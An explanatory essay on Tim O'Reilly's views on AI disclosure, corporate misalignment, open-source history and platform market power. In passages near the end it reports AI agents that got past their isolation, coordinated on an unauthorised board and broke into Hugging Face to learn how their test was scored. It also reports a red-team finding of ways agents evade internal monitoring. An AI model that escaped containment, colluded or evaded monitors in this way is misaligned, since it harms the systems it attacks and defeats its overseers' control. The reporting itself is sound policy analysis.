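# Tim O'Reilly on AI disclosure, open-source traditions and AI market power

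## Who is Tim O'Reilly, and why does he compare corporations to misaligned AI?

Tim O'Reilly is an American publisher and conference organiser. He founded O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and runs courses for programmers, and he helped popularise the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". Since 2023 he has argued about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want from it, and many of them fear a future system too capable for anyone to stop. O'Reilly argues that companies run for profit have been misaligned machines for decades, and that AI will go wrong mainly by serving their goals. He bases his disclosure proposals on this comparison, and now develops them with the economist Ilan Strauss at the AI Disclosures Project.

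### Publishing, open source and Web 2.0

O'Reilly earned a classics degree at Harvard and in 1978 started a consultancy that wrote technical manuals. In 1984 it began keeping the rights to some of them, and it grew into a publisher. Many of its readers worked on programs with source code (the text programmers write) that anyone could obtain and alter. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, coined the name "open source" for such software in February 1998. A few months later, O'Reilly convened a summit where leading developers adopted the name, and he spread it through books and an annual convention.

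He did much the same for "Web 2.0". In *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), he thought the web businesses that survived the dot-com crash, unlike those that failed, ran services that improved as more people used them. Each search, link or review left data behind, better data drew more users, and a newcomer without the data could not catch up. He titled one section "Data is the Next Intel Inside", after the chip most PC makers depended on. In *O'Reilly on Web 2.0* (2005), a blogger summarized his principles, including the blunter claim that network effects from user contributions are "the key to market dominance".

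A second idea from those years, which he calls the architecture of participation, matters more for his later views on AI. His model for it is Unix, the operating system that Bell Labs developed in the 1970s. Unix consists largely of small programs that each do one job and read and write plain text. A user can chain them, so that one program finds some lines, the next sorts them and a third counts them. Anyone who dislikes the sorting program can write another and use it instead without asking permission, because the programs share only the format of the text they exchange. According to *How you can see the shape of emerging technologies by watching hackers*, this arrangement let people all over the world write programs "without any central coordination".

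Access to source code does not guarantee any of this. In *The Architecture of Participation* (2004), O'Reilly recalled Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, telling him that he could not have done the same for Windows even if he had had its source code. Too much of Windows was built in tightly coupled layers for one developer to replace a part. But O'Reilly also used the term more broadly, for any system "designed for user contribution", and he counted Amazon as a company that had added such an architecture to its shop. Amazon's customers could write reviews, which stayed with the company, but they could not replace any part of Amazon. An architecture of participation in this looser sense is compatible with the market dominance that he described a year later, while one in the stricter sense is a defence against it.

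### Morozov's charge

The writer Evgeny Morozov thought this ambiguity served a purpose. Before the split of 1998, the best-known case for sharing code was Richard Stallman's ethical case for "free software". Stallman argued that users have a right to run, study, copy and improve the programs they depend on, and he wrote a licence that obliges anyone who distributes a modified program to pass those rights on. In *The Meme Hustler*, an essay for the magazine *The Baffler*, Morozov (2013) charged O'Reilly with replacing this argument about rights with one about innovation and efficiency, which suited business and imposed no duties on anyone. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Is open government a bad thing?* reproduced, he wrote that O'Reilly had redefined freedom "as the freedom of developers to do as they wished". The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn (2013) agreed, and in *The Punditocracy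 of Unelected Technocrats* he counted O'Reilly among the spin doctors who "wear the trappings of advocates for software freedom".

O'Reilly's own words give the charge some support. In a July 2001 post preserved on his archive page, *Open Source Software*, he argued that the freedom of creators to offer their work on whatever terms they like, and of recipients to take it or leave it, comes before all of Stallman's freedoms. He conceded that this might sound like "warmed over Ayn Rand". But the story of a business takeover is too simple. In *Quick Notes to that Turd of an Article*, a developer who took part in the events recalled that by 1998 people used "free" for demos, malware and everything in between, so anyone promoting Linux needed a clearer word.

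O'Reilly replied to Morozov in two comments, which the P2P Foundation reprinted. He said that a tradition of sharing code without conditions was older than Stallman's licence and more generous, "a gift with no strings attached". He also denied that a change of vocabulary had handed the internet to large companies, and blamed the move to the cloud. Stallman's licence takes effect when someone distributes a program, and Google distributed nothing because it ran its search engine on its own machines. O'Reilly says he warned Stallman of this in Berlin in 1999, and that Stallman said it "didn't matter". O'Reilly reasoned that once software was cheap and common, companies would use data to lock customers in instead, and he urged the free-software movement to campaign for open data.

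O'Reilly has the stronger argument about the cause of Google's power, because no choice of label would have made the licence bind a company that ships no code. Morozov had already answered this point in his essay, writing that licences were only ever a means and that a movement still arguing about users' rights might have found another means for the cloud. O'Reilly did foresee lock-in through data, but he also recommended it in 2005, when he listed control over data sources that rivals would find hard to recreate as a feature of Web 2.0 companies.

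### The company as a machine with one goal

By 2017 he was citing the same companies as a warning. His book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* describes the economy as having an objective function, the machine learning term for the quantity a system is set to maximise. In a passage quoted in ImpactAlpha's *WTF?*, he wrote, "There is a master algorithm that rules our society," and explained that he meant a rule business had adopted decades earlier, to maximise value for shareholders.

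O'Reilly used Facebook to connect software to economics. Its engineers built a news feed to show people more of what they liked and shared, expecting this to bring friends closer, but the result was partisan rage and an opening for Russian bots. Economists who taught that a business exists to increase its profits, and that boards should pay chief executives mainly in stock, likewise expected general prosperity. In *What'd I miss?*, a look back at the book at the end of 2017, O'Reilly blamed these economists for rising inequality and the opioid epidemic. He called capital markets "the first rogue AI" and admitted that the claim was extravagant. For AI itself, he used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He wrote that people should fear that AI will never get a mind of its own and will go on carrying out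 wishes that nobody thought through.

The fullest version came in June 2023, after more than 350 business and technical leaders had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One picture behind such fears is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that runs a paperclip factory and ends by consuming the world's resources. O'Reilly answered in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023) that "we have already created a race of paperclip maximizers". He took up the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and reasoned as follows:

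1. A company is a machine to which people have given an objective function.
2. The function is profit, or the share price.
3. The executives and directors who should restrain the machine hold stock options, so they earn by the same function, and their restraint fails.
4. Companies build and own AI, so AI will inherit their objective.

He concluded that nobody can expect AI to serve human flourishing until companies serve it too. He proposed remedies that included research into training models on several goals at once, and regular disclosure and auditing of how companies manage their AI.

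### Testing the premises

O'Reilly himself quoted a remark that challenges the idea that a company maximises one thing. He said that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told him, "We [humans] don't optimize. We satisfice." To satisfice, a word from the economist Herbert Simon, is to look for a result that is good enough on several counts. O'Reilly offered the remark as a model for AI, but if it also describes how Nadella runs Microsoft, then one of the largest companies in the world is not a paperclip maximiser.

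Google is another awkward case that O'Reilly himself raised. In a 2021 interview, INET's *The Master Algorithm*, he praised the search engine of Google's first ten or fifteen years. It ranked pages by hundreds of factors, none of them price, and kept advertising off to the side. Its engineers watched for the "long click", when a user follows a link and does not come back, which suggested that the page had answered the question. Larry Page, the co-founder, said he wanted people to find what they were looking for and leave. Google sold shares to the public in 2004, so for part of that time it showed this restraint even with outside shareholders. O'Reilly suggested that a company in a growing market can earn more without making anyone worse off, but turns on its users and suppliers when growth slows. He put this as a question he had yet to check. If he is right, the profit motive is a pressure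 that varies with circumstances rather than a fixed command, which is a weaker claim but easier to believe.

O'Reilly's main example of failed restraint is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its opioid OxyContin. But the Sackler family owned Purdue privately, so the case shows owners pursuing profit, and we learn little from it about managers corrupted by stock options. OpenAI is a better test of whether overseers' pay matters, because a non-profit board controlled it and the board's independent directors held no stake in the business. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from the affair. The result only partly supports O'Reilly's argument.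 Directors with no money at stake did act against management, as he would predict, but it did not help, because employees and investors had plenty at stake. The profit motive seems to extend well beyond the pay of a few executives. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, were similarly critical of unusual legal forms, calling OpenAI's "capped-profit" and Anthropic's "public-benefit" structures "accountability shields".

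The argument also uses "inheritance" in two senses without separating them. In the first, a company designs a product to serve its revenue, as social media firms did with their feeds, and nothing suggests that AI firms are immune to this. In the second, the model itself acquires the company's goal. But developers train a model to predict text, earn good ratings from people and complete tasks, and it may learn from this to pursue things that no one at the company wanted. Reforming the company would do a good deal to stop it from designing products around revenue, but might not stop the model from learning unwanted goals.

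Some legal scholars nonetheless think the comparison is sound. In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel likens the problem of getting an AI to serve its user to what corporate lawyers call agency costs, the losses that arise when managers serve themselves instead of the owners. Weitzel likens the problem of getting it to serve society to the old dispute over what corporations are for. On this view, lawyers have a century of practice at making agents with different interests and better information work towards a shared end, and that experience can be used in AI governance. Strine (2025) likewise warns against letting the novelty of AI obscure "the hard-won lessons of human experience".

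A commenter on the LessWrong post *My take on AI alignment corporate misalignment and DAOs* pointed out that the early colonial corporations were rivalrous and extractive from the beginning. This complicates one part of O'Reilly's account. He dates the master algorithm to a doctrine of recent decades, which implies that companies once had better aims and could be corrected by changing the rule.

The deeper objection is that companies are slow and made of people. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, courts can seize the files, and a regulator who is years late may still win. Purdue did eventually face consequences. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* points out that comforting analogies of this sort assume that "history is continuous", so that people will be able to deal with the new trouble as they dealt with the old. O'Reilly's own examples offer little comfort, because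 if people could not govern slow-moving companies, they have even more reason to worry about AI that acts in seconds.

### What he thinks of existential risk

O'Reilly has never had much patience with that worry. In an answer for the website Edge, he suggested that AI might be like a many-celled creature with humans as its microbiome, the bacteria that live inside a body and help keep it going. He repeated the idea in a 2017 interview that Slashdot's *Tim O'Reilly: Don't Fear AI, Fear Ourselves* quoted.

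In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quoted the letter's description of laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict or reliably control". O'Reilly responded on 14 April with *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). He asked whether an aligned AI would serve the values of idealists or those of a company bound to its shareholders. He wrote that the systems were still under human control ("For now, at least, they do what they are told"), so the public needed to know what companies were telling the systems to do. He doubted that a pause would teach anyone much, and asked whether an "assembly line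 pause" in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, would have revealed what mass production was about to do to society.

This is a fair point about forecasting. It is a weaker answer to the fear of losing control, because people can stop an assembly line by cutting the power, which might not work on an AI. O'Reilly also made an exception that is wider than he seems to have intended. He wrote that some decisions are "one way doors", a phrase he borrowed from Jeff Bezos, and that these may need outside rules ahead of industry practice. His example was the spread of small models that run on a laptop. An AI escaping human control would clearly be a one-way door too, so by his own test the letter's signatories had a case for acting early.

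In October 2025 he and Strauss put the position more sharply, writing that "market competition, not rogue models" drives the risks that companies ought to disclose. They accepted the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but adopted slowly, as other technologies are, and inferred that its risks are normal too and come from markets. When they reposted the article as *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (2025), they added that talk of superintelligence leads people to neglect real-world harms.

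The inference depends on its "if", and O'Reilly himself was not sure of that premise. *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* excerpts a look ahead to 2026 in which he and his colleague Mike Loukides compared the normal-technology view with an "economic singularity", where AI takes over most cognitive work within the decade. They expected something in between. Both scenarios concern how fast the economy changes and leave out the possibility of a system that its makers cannot control.

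Such a system appeared in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

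This is hard to reconcile with "they do what they are told", even with the qualifier "for now", because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and they got round it. Profit doesn't explain what they were after either, which counts against the claim that AI simply inherits its owner's objective. O'Reilly's earlier argument in *WTF?* fits much better, since machines chasing a score by means their makers never intended are very nearly his enchanted brooms. His account of companies also partly applies. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor precautions, and a firm in a race has reasons to skimp on those. The pause letter had named both the race and the loss of control as dangers. O'Reilly took up the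 race and played down the loss of control, though the race may well lead to it.

O'Reilly brought up the break-in himself in his essay *Human-Pilled* (29 October 2026). "Left to itself, an agent just runs," he wrote. He compared this to Mickey Mouse, who knows enough magic to start the brooms but not to stop them, and said "we're at about that stage". He did not revise what he and Strauss had written about rogue models a year earlier. He concluded that AI needs human experts to give it focus, and complained that the laboratories study how to keep AI from going rogue but neglect how to create new economic opportunities for people. He also wrote that only a human sets a model's knowledge in motion, though he added in brackets that this "is changing a little" now that people give agents long-running tasks.

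## What does he want AI companies to disclose, and would it make AI safer?

O'Reilly wants AI companies to report the figures they already use to run their products, regularly and in a standard form. Regulators, auditors and the public could then see what the companies are aiming for, and regulators could later write better rules. The idea grew out of his earlier proposals about government regulation in general.

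### Regulation by measurement

In September 2011 O'Reilly complained online about a federal programme that offered states $7.6 billion to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. After eighteen months about 7,500 homeowners had received money, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. He thought officials should have set banks a target for the number of mortgages relieved and checked whether they met it, instead of managing the process. Tim McCormick, who reposted the complaint on his website, traced the phrase "algorithmic regulation" to it.

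O'Reilly developed the phrase into a method in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. The method has four conditions:

1. The regulator understands in depth what outcome it wants.
2. It measures in real time whether it is getting that outcome.
3. It has rules that adjust as new data arrive.
4. From time to time it checks whether the rules themselves are correct.

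His best example in government was a central bank, which publishes its data and adjusts interest rates when the economy drifts off target. Legislators would write goals and limits into law. Regulators would treat the detailed rules as programmers treat code, rewriting any that the data showed were not working.

Morozov, the critic of O'Reilly's open-source history, objected within months. In *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he wrote that such systems take "politics, with all its noise, friction, and discontent" out of political decisions. Officials who can point to a measured result no longer have to bargain with citizens or explain themselves, although someone still had to choose which result to measure. McCormick raised a similar point with O'Reilly on Twitter in 2014, asking whether some problems can't have a clear goal because people's values conflict.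 O'Reilly replied that you don't ignore a technique because it can't solve every problem. McCormick later asked what the goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, and the thread he posted contains no answer.

O'Reilly partly answered this, since elected legislators choose the goals in his scheme. But he often left that step out of his examples. He praised ride services such as Lyft for letting passengers' ratings replace regulation, "seemingly with no ill effect". Those ratings measure what passengers care about, but not traffic or drivers' pay, which a city may also care about.

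By 2016 he was asking how people could judge an algorithm whose rules they cannot see. Facebook had just refused to publish its guidelines for spotting clickbait, saying spammers would learn to get round them. In *Whose Black Box Do You Trust?*, which O'Reilly Media published that year, he offered four tests. Have the creators stated the outcome they want, in a way outsiders can verify? Can anyone measure success? Do the creators' goals match the users'? Does the algorithm lead both creators and users to better long-term decisions? An aircraft autopilot does well on the first two, because everyone knows where the plane should go and investigators study every crash. He thought Google's search and Facebook's news feed did fairly well on the first three, and left the fourth open.

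Fake news on Facebook, which O'Reilly discussed in *WTF?*, soon presented a problem that only his fourth test, the long-term one, could catch. A false story that flatters its readers can do well on the other measures he had accepted, because they click on it, stay and share it with friends. He had given no way to measure the long-term test. In *Media in the Age of Algorithms* he argued that Facebook had made itself a gatekeeper by curating the feed and needed to do the job well. He cited Google as a company that had spent two decades sorting good pages from bad without simply picking winners.

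### The accounting analogy

In 2023 O'Reilly went further and called for AI companies to disclose the methods they use internally to measure and control their systems. He did so in the essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, which is dated 15 June on his company's Radar site but 14 April in his own archive, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*.

His argument starts with medieval merchants, who voluntarily invented bookkeeping to keep track of their own ventures. Standard rules came centuries later, a history O'Reilly recounts in *One Year Later* (2025), a reposted essay with a new foreword. After the crash of 1929, American accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" (GAAP), drawn from what businesses already did. Laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)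 and report their finances truthfully in a standard format. Congress left the details to the accountants, who since 1973 have worked them out through a non-profit standards board.

O'Reilly argues that AI companies have reached the merchants' stage. They collect data on how people use their models, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), filter the output and retrain models that behave badly. Outsiders learn about this work from occasional research papers, earnings calls or whistleblowers, and cannot compare one year with the next. He wants regulators to begin with "the measurement and control methods already used" by developers, because he expects measures invented by outsiders to sound plausible but prove impractical. The companies would agree on a common set of metrics, and regulators would require them to report the results. He also wants an independent standards body,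 an agency with powers like the SEC's to enforce the standards, and auditors whom companies must let in to check the figures.

He gave more detail that October, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required some developers to share the results of their red teaming. O'Reilly (2023), in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, wanted companies to report much more:

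- where their training data came from, and whether they also train on what users type;
- operating metrics, such as which uses they forbid, how they enforce the ban, and what new risks have turned up since release;
- how they handle complaints;
- how well their fixes for known weaknesses work over time;
- how much energy they use.

After reading the full order, O'Reilly added a gloomy postscript saying that the big companies had "hit a home run". The testing rule covered only future models trained with far more computing power than any existing one, so it would not apply to ChatGPT or its rivals.

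The accounting analogy is weak in one respect, because a merchant's books show what lenders and tax collectors also want to know, whether the business makes money, while an AI company's dashboard shows what the company wants to know. If the company doesn't track how many teenagers come to depend on its chatbot, a law requiring it to report what it tracks won't reveal the number. Still, O'Reilly mainly wants to learn what companies are aiming for, and a regulator could learn a good deal about that from their engagement targets.

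He accepted that governments might not be able to wait for industry practice on national security or on what he called "one way doors", steps that are very hard to reverse. With a register of models, a government would at least know whom to contact. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that the public cannot see who is responsible for the technology's benefits and risks, and that simple registration is the place to start. O'Reilly collaborated on a longer version, *AI Model Registries* (2024), in which McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed that developers file commercial and safety information on their most advanced models before public release. He likes registration because it commits a government to very little. Officials can decide what to regulate later, when they will know who has built which models.

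### The AI Disclosures Project

O'Reilly and Strauss began the AI Disclosures Project in early 2024, and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, announced it that July. The two had already worked with the economist Mariana Mazzucato at University College London on how annual reports let big technology companies conceal their market power. The Omidyar Network and the Sloan and McGovern foundations fund the project. By August 2025 its newsletter, *Asimov's Addendum*, had more than a thousand subscribers and more than fifty posts.

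The project has a broader idea of disclosure than most lawmakers. By mid-2024, legislators in 15 American states had considered at least 40 bills on disclosing the use of AI, most of which would have required warning consumers that a machine had written a text or made a decision. In *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025), the project called this a "very narrow vision". A label on a chatbot's answer doesn't show what the company trained the chatbot to achieve.

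The original plan was to collect the best practices of leading companies and turn them into a standard. In the foreword to *One Year Later*, the project's leaders admitted that they "didn't get very far initially" because the technology was too young to have a settled vocabulary. But they had noticed that software companies already keep telemetry, which consists of automatic logs and traces of what a system did and how well it performed. Regulators could use these records instead of designing forms.

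The project's main evidence for doing so is a survey of research papers, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" to find research on risky uses of AI. When a paper came from several institutions, they divided the credit in proportion to the number of authors at each.

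Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers touched on these risks. Companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while universities produced 53. On persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, companies produced 6 and universities 16. None of those 22 papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, though families were already suing over both. Most of the companies' influential safety research was about training and testing models before release.

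Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their figures leave room for doubt about the incentives, because universities have no chatbot to protect and their share was only two points higher. Something else is probably holding both groups back. For the universities, a likelier explanation is that outsiders cannot get data on deployed systems, which the researchers also complain about. The companies do seem to follow their interests on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, since those failures lose them customers. They published 24 papers on it to the universities' 28, though they published less than half as many papers overall.

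The survey also counts publications, which cover only part of what companies find out. It leaves out system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, which often include tests for persuasion or misuse. A company that studied addiction and kept the results private would look the same in the survey as one that never studied it. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what companies know, though it is good evidence that the public knows little about AI in use.

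The researchers propose tiered access to the telemetry, with legal protection for companies that take part. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

### Using securities law

In October 2025, the project's paper *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed fitting AI into the reports that American public companies already file with the SEC, which enforces the disclosure rules. What companies must disclose in those reports depends on what is "material". Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For an uncertain event, they weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be.

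Companies file a 10-K every year to describe their business and its risks, and an 8-K within four business days of certain important events. In 2023 the SEC added a cybersecurity item to the 8-K and a matching section to the 10-K, and Strauss and colleagues want equivalent additions for AI. The new 8-K item would cover AI incidents with a material effect on the business. In the 10-K, a company would explain where it uses AI, who is responsible for it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which outside models or cloud providers it could not do without.

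Suppose a listed bank changes the model that sets interest rates on its personal loans, and for two months the new version undercharges risky borrowers. The change alone requires no action. The bank's staff notice that defaults have moved well away from their usual level, which the brief treats as a signal to alert the lawyers. If the lawyers estimate the loss at $300 million and the bank earns $1 billion a year, an investor would plainly care, and the bank has four business days to file an 8-K. Under the cybersecurity rule, the four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision delays the deadline. In its next 10-K, the bank would have to describe the controls that should have caught the error.

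Now suppose the model instead turns away several thousand creditworthy people, and the bank loses $2 million in business. This is worse for the applicants than the first case, but it is trivial for an investor unless a lawsuit or a regulator makes it expensive, so the bank might file nothing. Securities law protects people as shareholders, and it covers other harms only when they affect the company's finances.

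The brief's other difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when it appeared, and private companies do not file these reports. Until 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's wealth or income test, and excluded employees paid in stock from the count. A fund that pools money from many investors counts as one holder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind each fund, narrow the exemption for employees, and require companies to report once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Congress would have to approve at least some of these changes, and it loosened the rules in 2012 to help companies raise money.

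### Metrics, enforcement and unknown dangers

The most obvious worry is that companies will report whatever makes them look good. In 2021 O'Reilly analyzed Jeff Bezos's last letter to Amazon's shareholders and found that Bezos had measured the value Amazon created for each group in a different way, sometimes misleadingly. The securities brief examined 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, from November 2022 to September 2025, and used a language model to classify the tone of those with enough text. The model rated 4,952 as positive and 1,367 as negative. The filings hardly mentioned safety. Annual reports don't help much either. In their 2024 filings, 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk, but mostly in boilerplate.

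O'Reilly's answer to this is common standards and auditors, which do limit creative reporting in finance. But he would have the companies draft the first set of metrics, and they have an incentive to leave out any that make them look bad. Publishing a metric can also make it less reliable, because people can learn how to manipulate it. Facebook hid its clickbait rules for this reason, and the same problem applies to any measure that spammers or a company's own managers would like to manipulate.

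Enforcement matters at least as much as the wording of the rules. Strauss and colleagues say that disclosure about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity improved after prosecutions, and they credit the 2023 cybersecurity rule with more timely and comparable reports. This is encouraging, though better reporting is easier to show than better security. Disclosure changes behaviour when somebody can act on what they read. Investors can sell their shares, but a person whose employer chose the chatbot, or whose bank chose the model, may be unable to switch.

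O'Reilly's method is weakest against dangers that no one has thought to measure, because it starts with what companies already track. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026 by METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, provides an example. A METR researcher and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and also that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, when the testing began. Finding this gap took outsiders with deep access, because a faithful report of OpenAI's monitoring figures would have contained nothing about those runs, and a reader might have taken the omission as good news.

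### The laws and the evaluators

Legislators have passed disclosure laws, though not quite the ones O'Reilly asked for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which was the first item on O'Reilly's list. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents.

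Both laws set standard duties and provide for penalties, as he wanted, but neither makes companies regularly publish the engagement or revenue measures that guide their products. California's law also applies above a threshold of computing power and concentrates on catastrophes, the approach he had criticised in Biden's order. That approach is a good one if loss of control is the main danger, but it leaves most of the harm unreported if O'Reilly is right that harm will come mostly from how companies make money.

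Federal testing of AI models is still voluntary, and the testing centre has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way says the order followed a tip from another company that had found a way round the model's safeguards, and was not based on a systematic comparison with other models. Regular, comparable reports from every developer would have given officials better evidence.

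AI companies have come closest to providing the kind of auditors O'Reilly wants. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

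These evaluators can look for things that no metric covers, so they may be more useful for safety than a standard report. But they need the company's agreement, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and a bank cannot refuse the visit. The evaluators also have no common standard for comparing Anthropic's results with OpenAI's. And they look for dangerous behaviour in models, while O'Reilly also wants auditors to check what the business is optimising for.

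O'Reilly had stopped counting on regulators before any evaluator became involved. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the project was already looking to communication protocols as another way to get information out of AI systems. In *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, which O'Reilly Media published on 23 March 2026, he still argued that companies should disclose their business models and operating metrics. He and Strauss had hoped to write those metrics into AI governance while governments were willing to regulate, but "that window was very short," he wrote.

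## Why does he expect AI companies to abuse market power, and could open protocols prevent it?

O'Reilly expects AI companies to follow the pattern he believes Google and Amazon set, serving users well until they depend on the service and then selling the best places on the page. Since 2025 he has looked to open protocols, the shared rules by which independent systems exchange information, to keep any AI company from gaining that much power. The evidence that Amazon followed this pattern is fairly good, but the case for protocols is weaker because Google and Amazon built their own businesses on open protocols.

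### How a platform turns attention into rent

Economic rent is income that a firm earns from its position and not from producing something better or cheaper. O'Reilly doesn't object to all of it. In a 2019 essay for O'Reilly Media, he discussed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's point that an inventor earns extra income while briefly alone in a market, but that this can turn into a monopolist's income. O'Reilly Media's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* called the first kind "rising tide rents" and the second "robber baron rents." With Strauss and Mazzucato, O'Reilly worked out how an online platform moves from the first kind to the second.

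Their argument starts from the scarcity of attention. Amazon lists more products than anyone could look through, and Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, quoted Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Shoppers therefore rely on Amazon's ranking algorithm, which weighs many signals and puts the most likely match first. It works well enough that they learn to trust the order. In about 70% of Amazon searches, people never go past the first page.

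Amazon can profit from that habit once sellers have nowhere else to find as many customers. It can put paid results above the best ones, and shoppers will keep clicking near the top. Sellers who used to earn a high place by offering good value now have to buy it. O'Reilly and his colleagues call the proceeds algorithmic attention rents. Social media companies collect them differently, as he explained in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Tim O'Reilly on the attention economy*. They get people to spend more time on the site than they otherwise would and sell that time to advertisers.

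An example with invented numbers shows who pays. A shopper buys whichever of two kettles appears first. Kettle A costs its seller $18, sells for $30 and is worth $45 to the shopper. Kettle B costs its seller $25, sells for $35 and is worth $42 to the shopper. These figures leave out the platform's ordinary commission.

| | Shopper gains | Seller A gains | Seller B gains | Platform gains | Total |
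|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ranks first on merit | $15 | $12 | $0 | $0 | $27 |
| B pays $8 to come first | $7 | $0 | $2 | $8 | $17 |
| A pays $10 to come first again | $15 | $2 | $0 | $10 | $27 |

When B buys the top place, the platform gains $8 and the other three together lose $18. Seller A will soon win the place back by paying $10, because B can't afford to pay more than its $10 margin. The shopper sees the better kettle again and notices nothing, but A has given up most of its profit for a position it used to get free, and will probably try to raise its price.

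Companies do buy ads defensively like this. Rivals' ads can draw away 6% to 20% of searches for a brand's name when the brand doesn't buy the top ad, compared with 1% to 3% when it does.

### The Amazon studies

In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argued on legal and economic grounds that people who rely on a platform to tell them what is good can't notice when it gets worse. This challenges the common assumption among competition lawyers that a platform can't get away with worse results for long, because "competition is just a click away". The paper proposed defining a platform as dominant if it can disregard much of what it knows about the products on offer and still make a profit. Amazon's advertising business was then worth $37.7 billion a year, and sellers paid it $68.62 billion in 2025, according to Donovan's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*.

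In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) analyzed the results of more than 2,000 Amazon searches. They identified the three most-clicked products in each and estimated how far price, quality and screen position explained the clicks. The most-clicked ads were one-third less relevant and, on average, 17% more expensive than the most-clicked ordinary results, about the price gap between the two kettles. Screen position strongly predicted clicks. Users paid less attention to price and relevance among the five most prominent positions, four of which were typically ads, than further down.

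This last finding matters most, because the theory requires shoppers to be less careful at the top of the page. Another possible explanation is that people who care little about price tend to click on the first thing they see. The study also measured clicks, and it cannot show what people would have bought without ads.

Some ads probably do shoppers no harm. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), an independent study, reproduces a page of Amazon results that begins with four ads. The first is for a product that Amazon's ordinary ranking put second. A shopper who clicked it lost very little, and the seller paid for a position its product had nearly earned, much as in the last row of the table.

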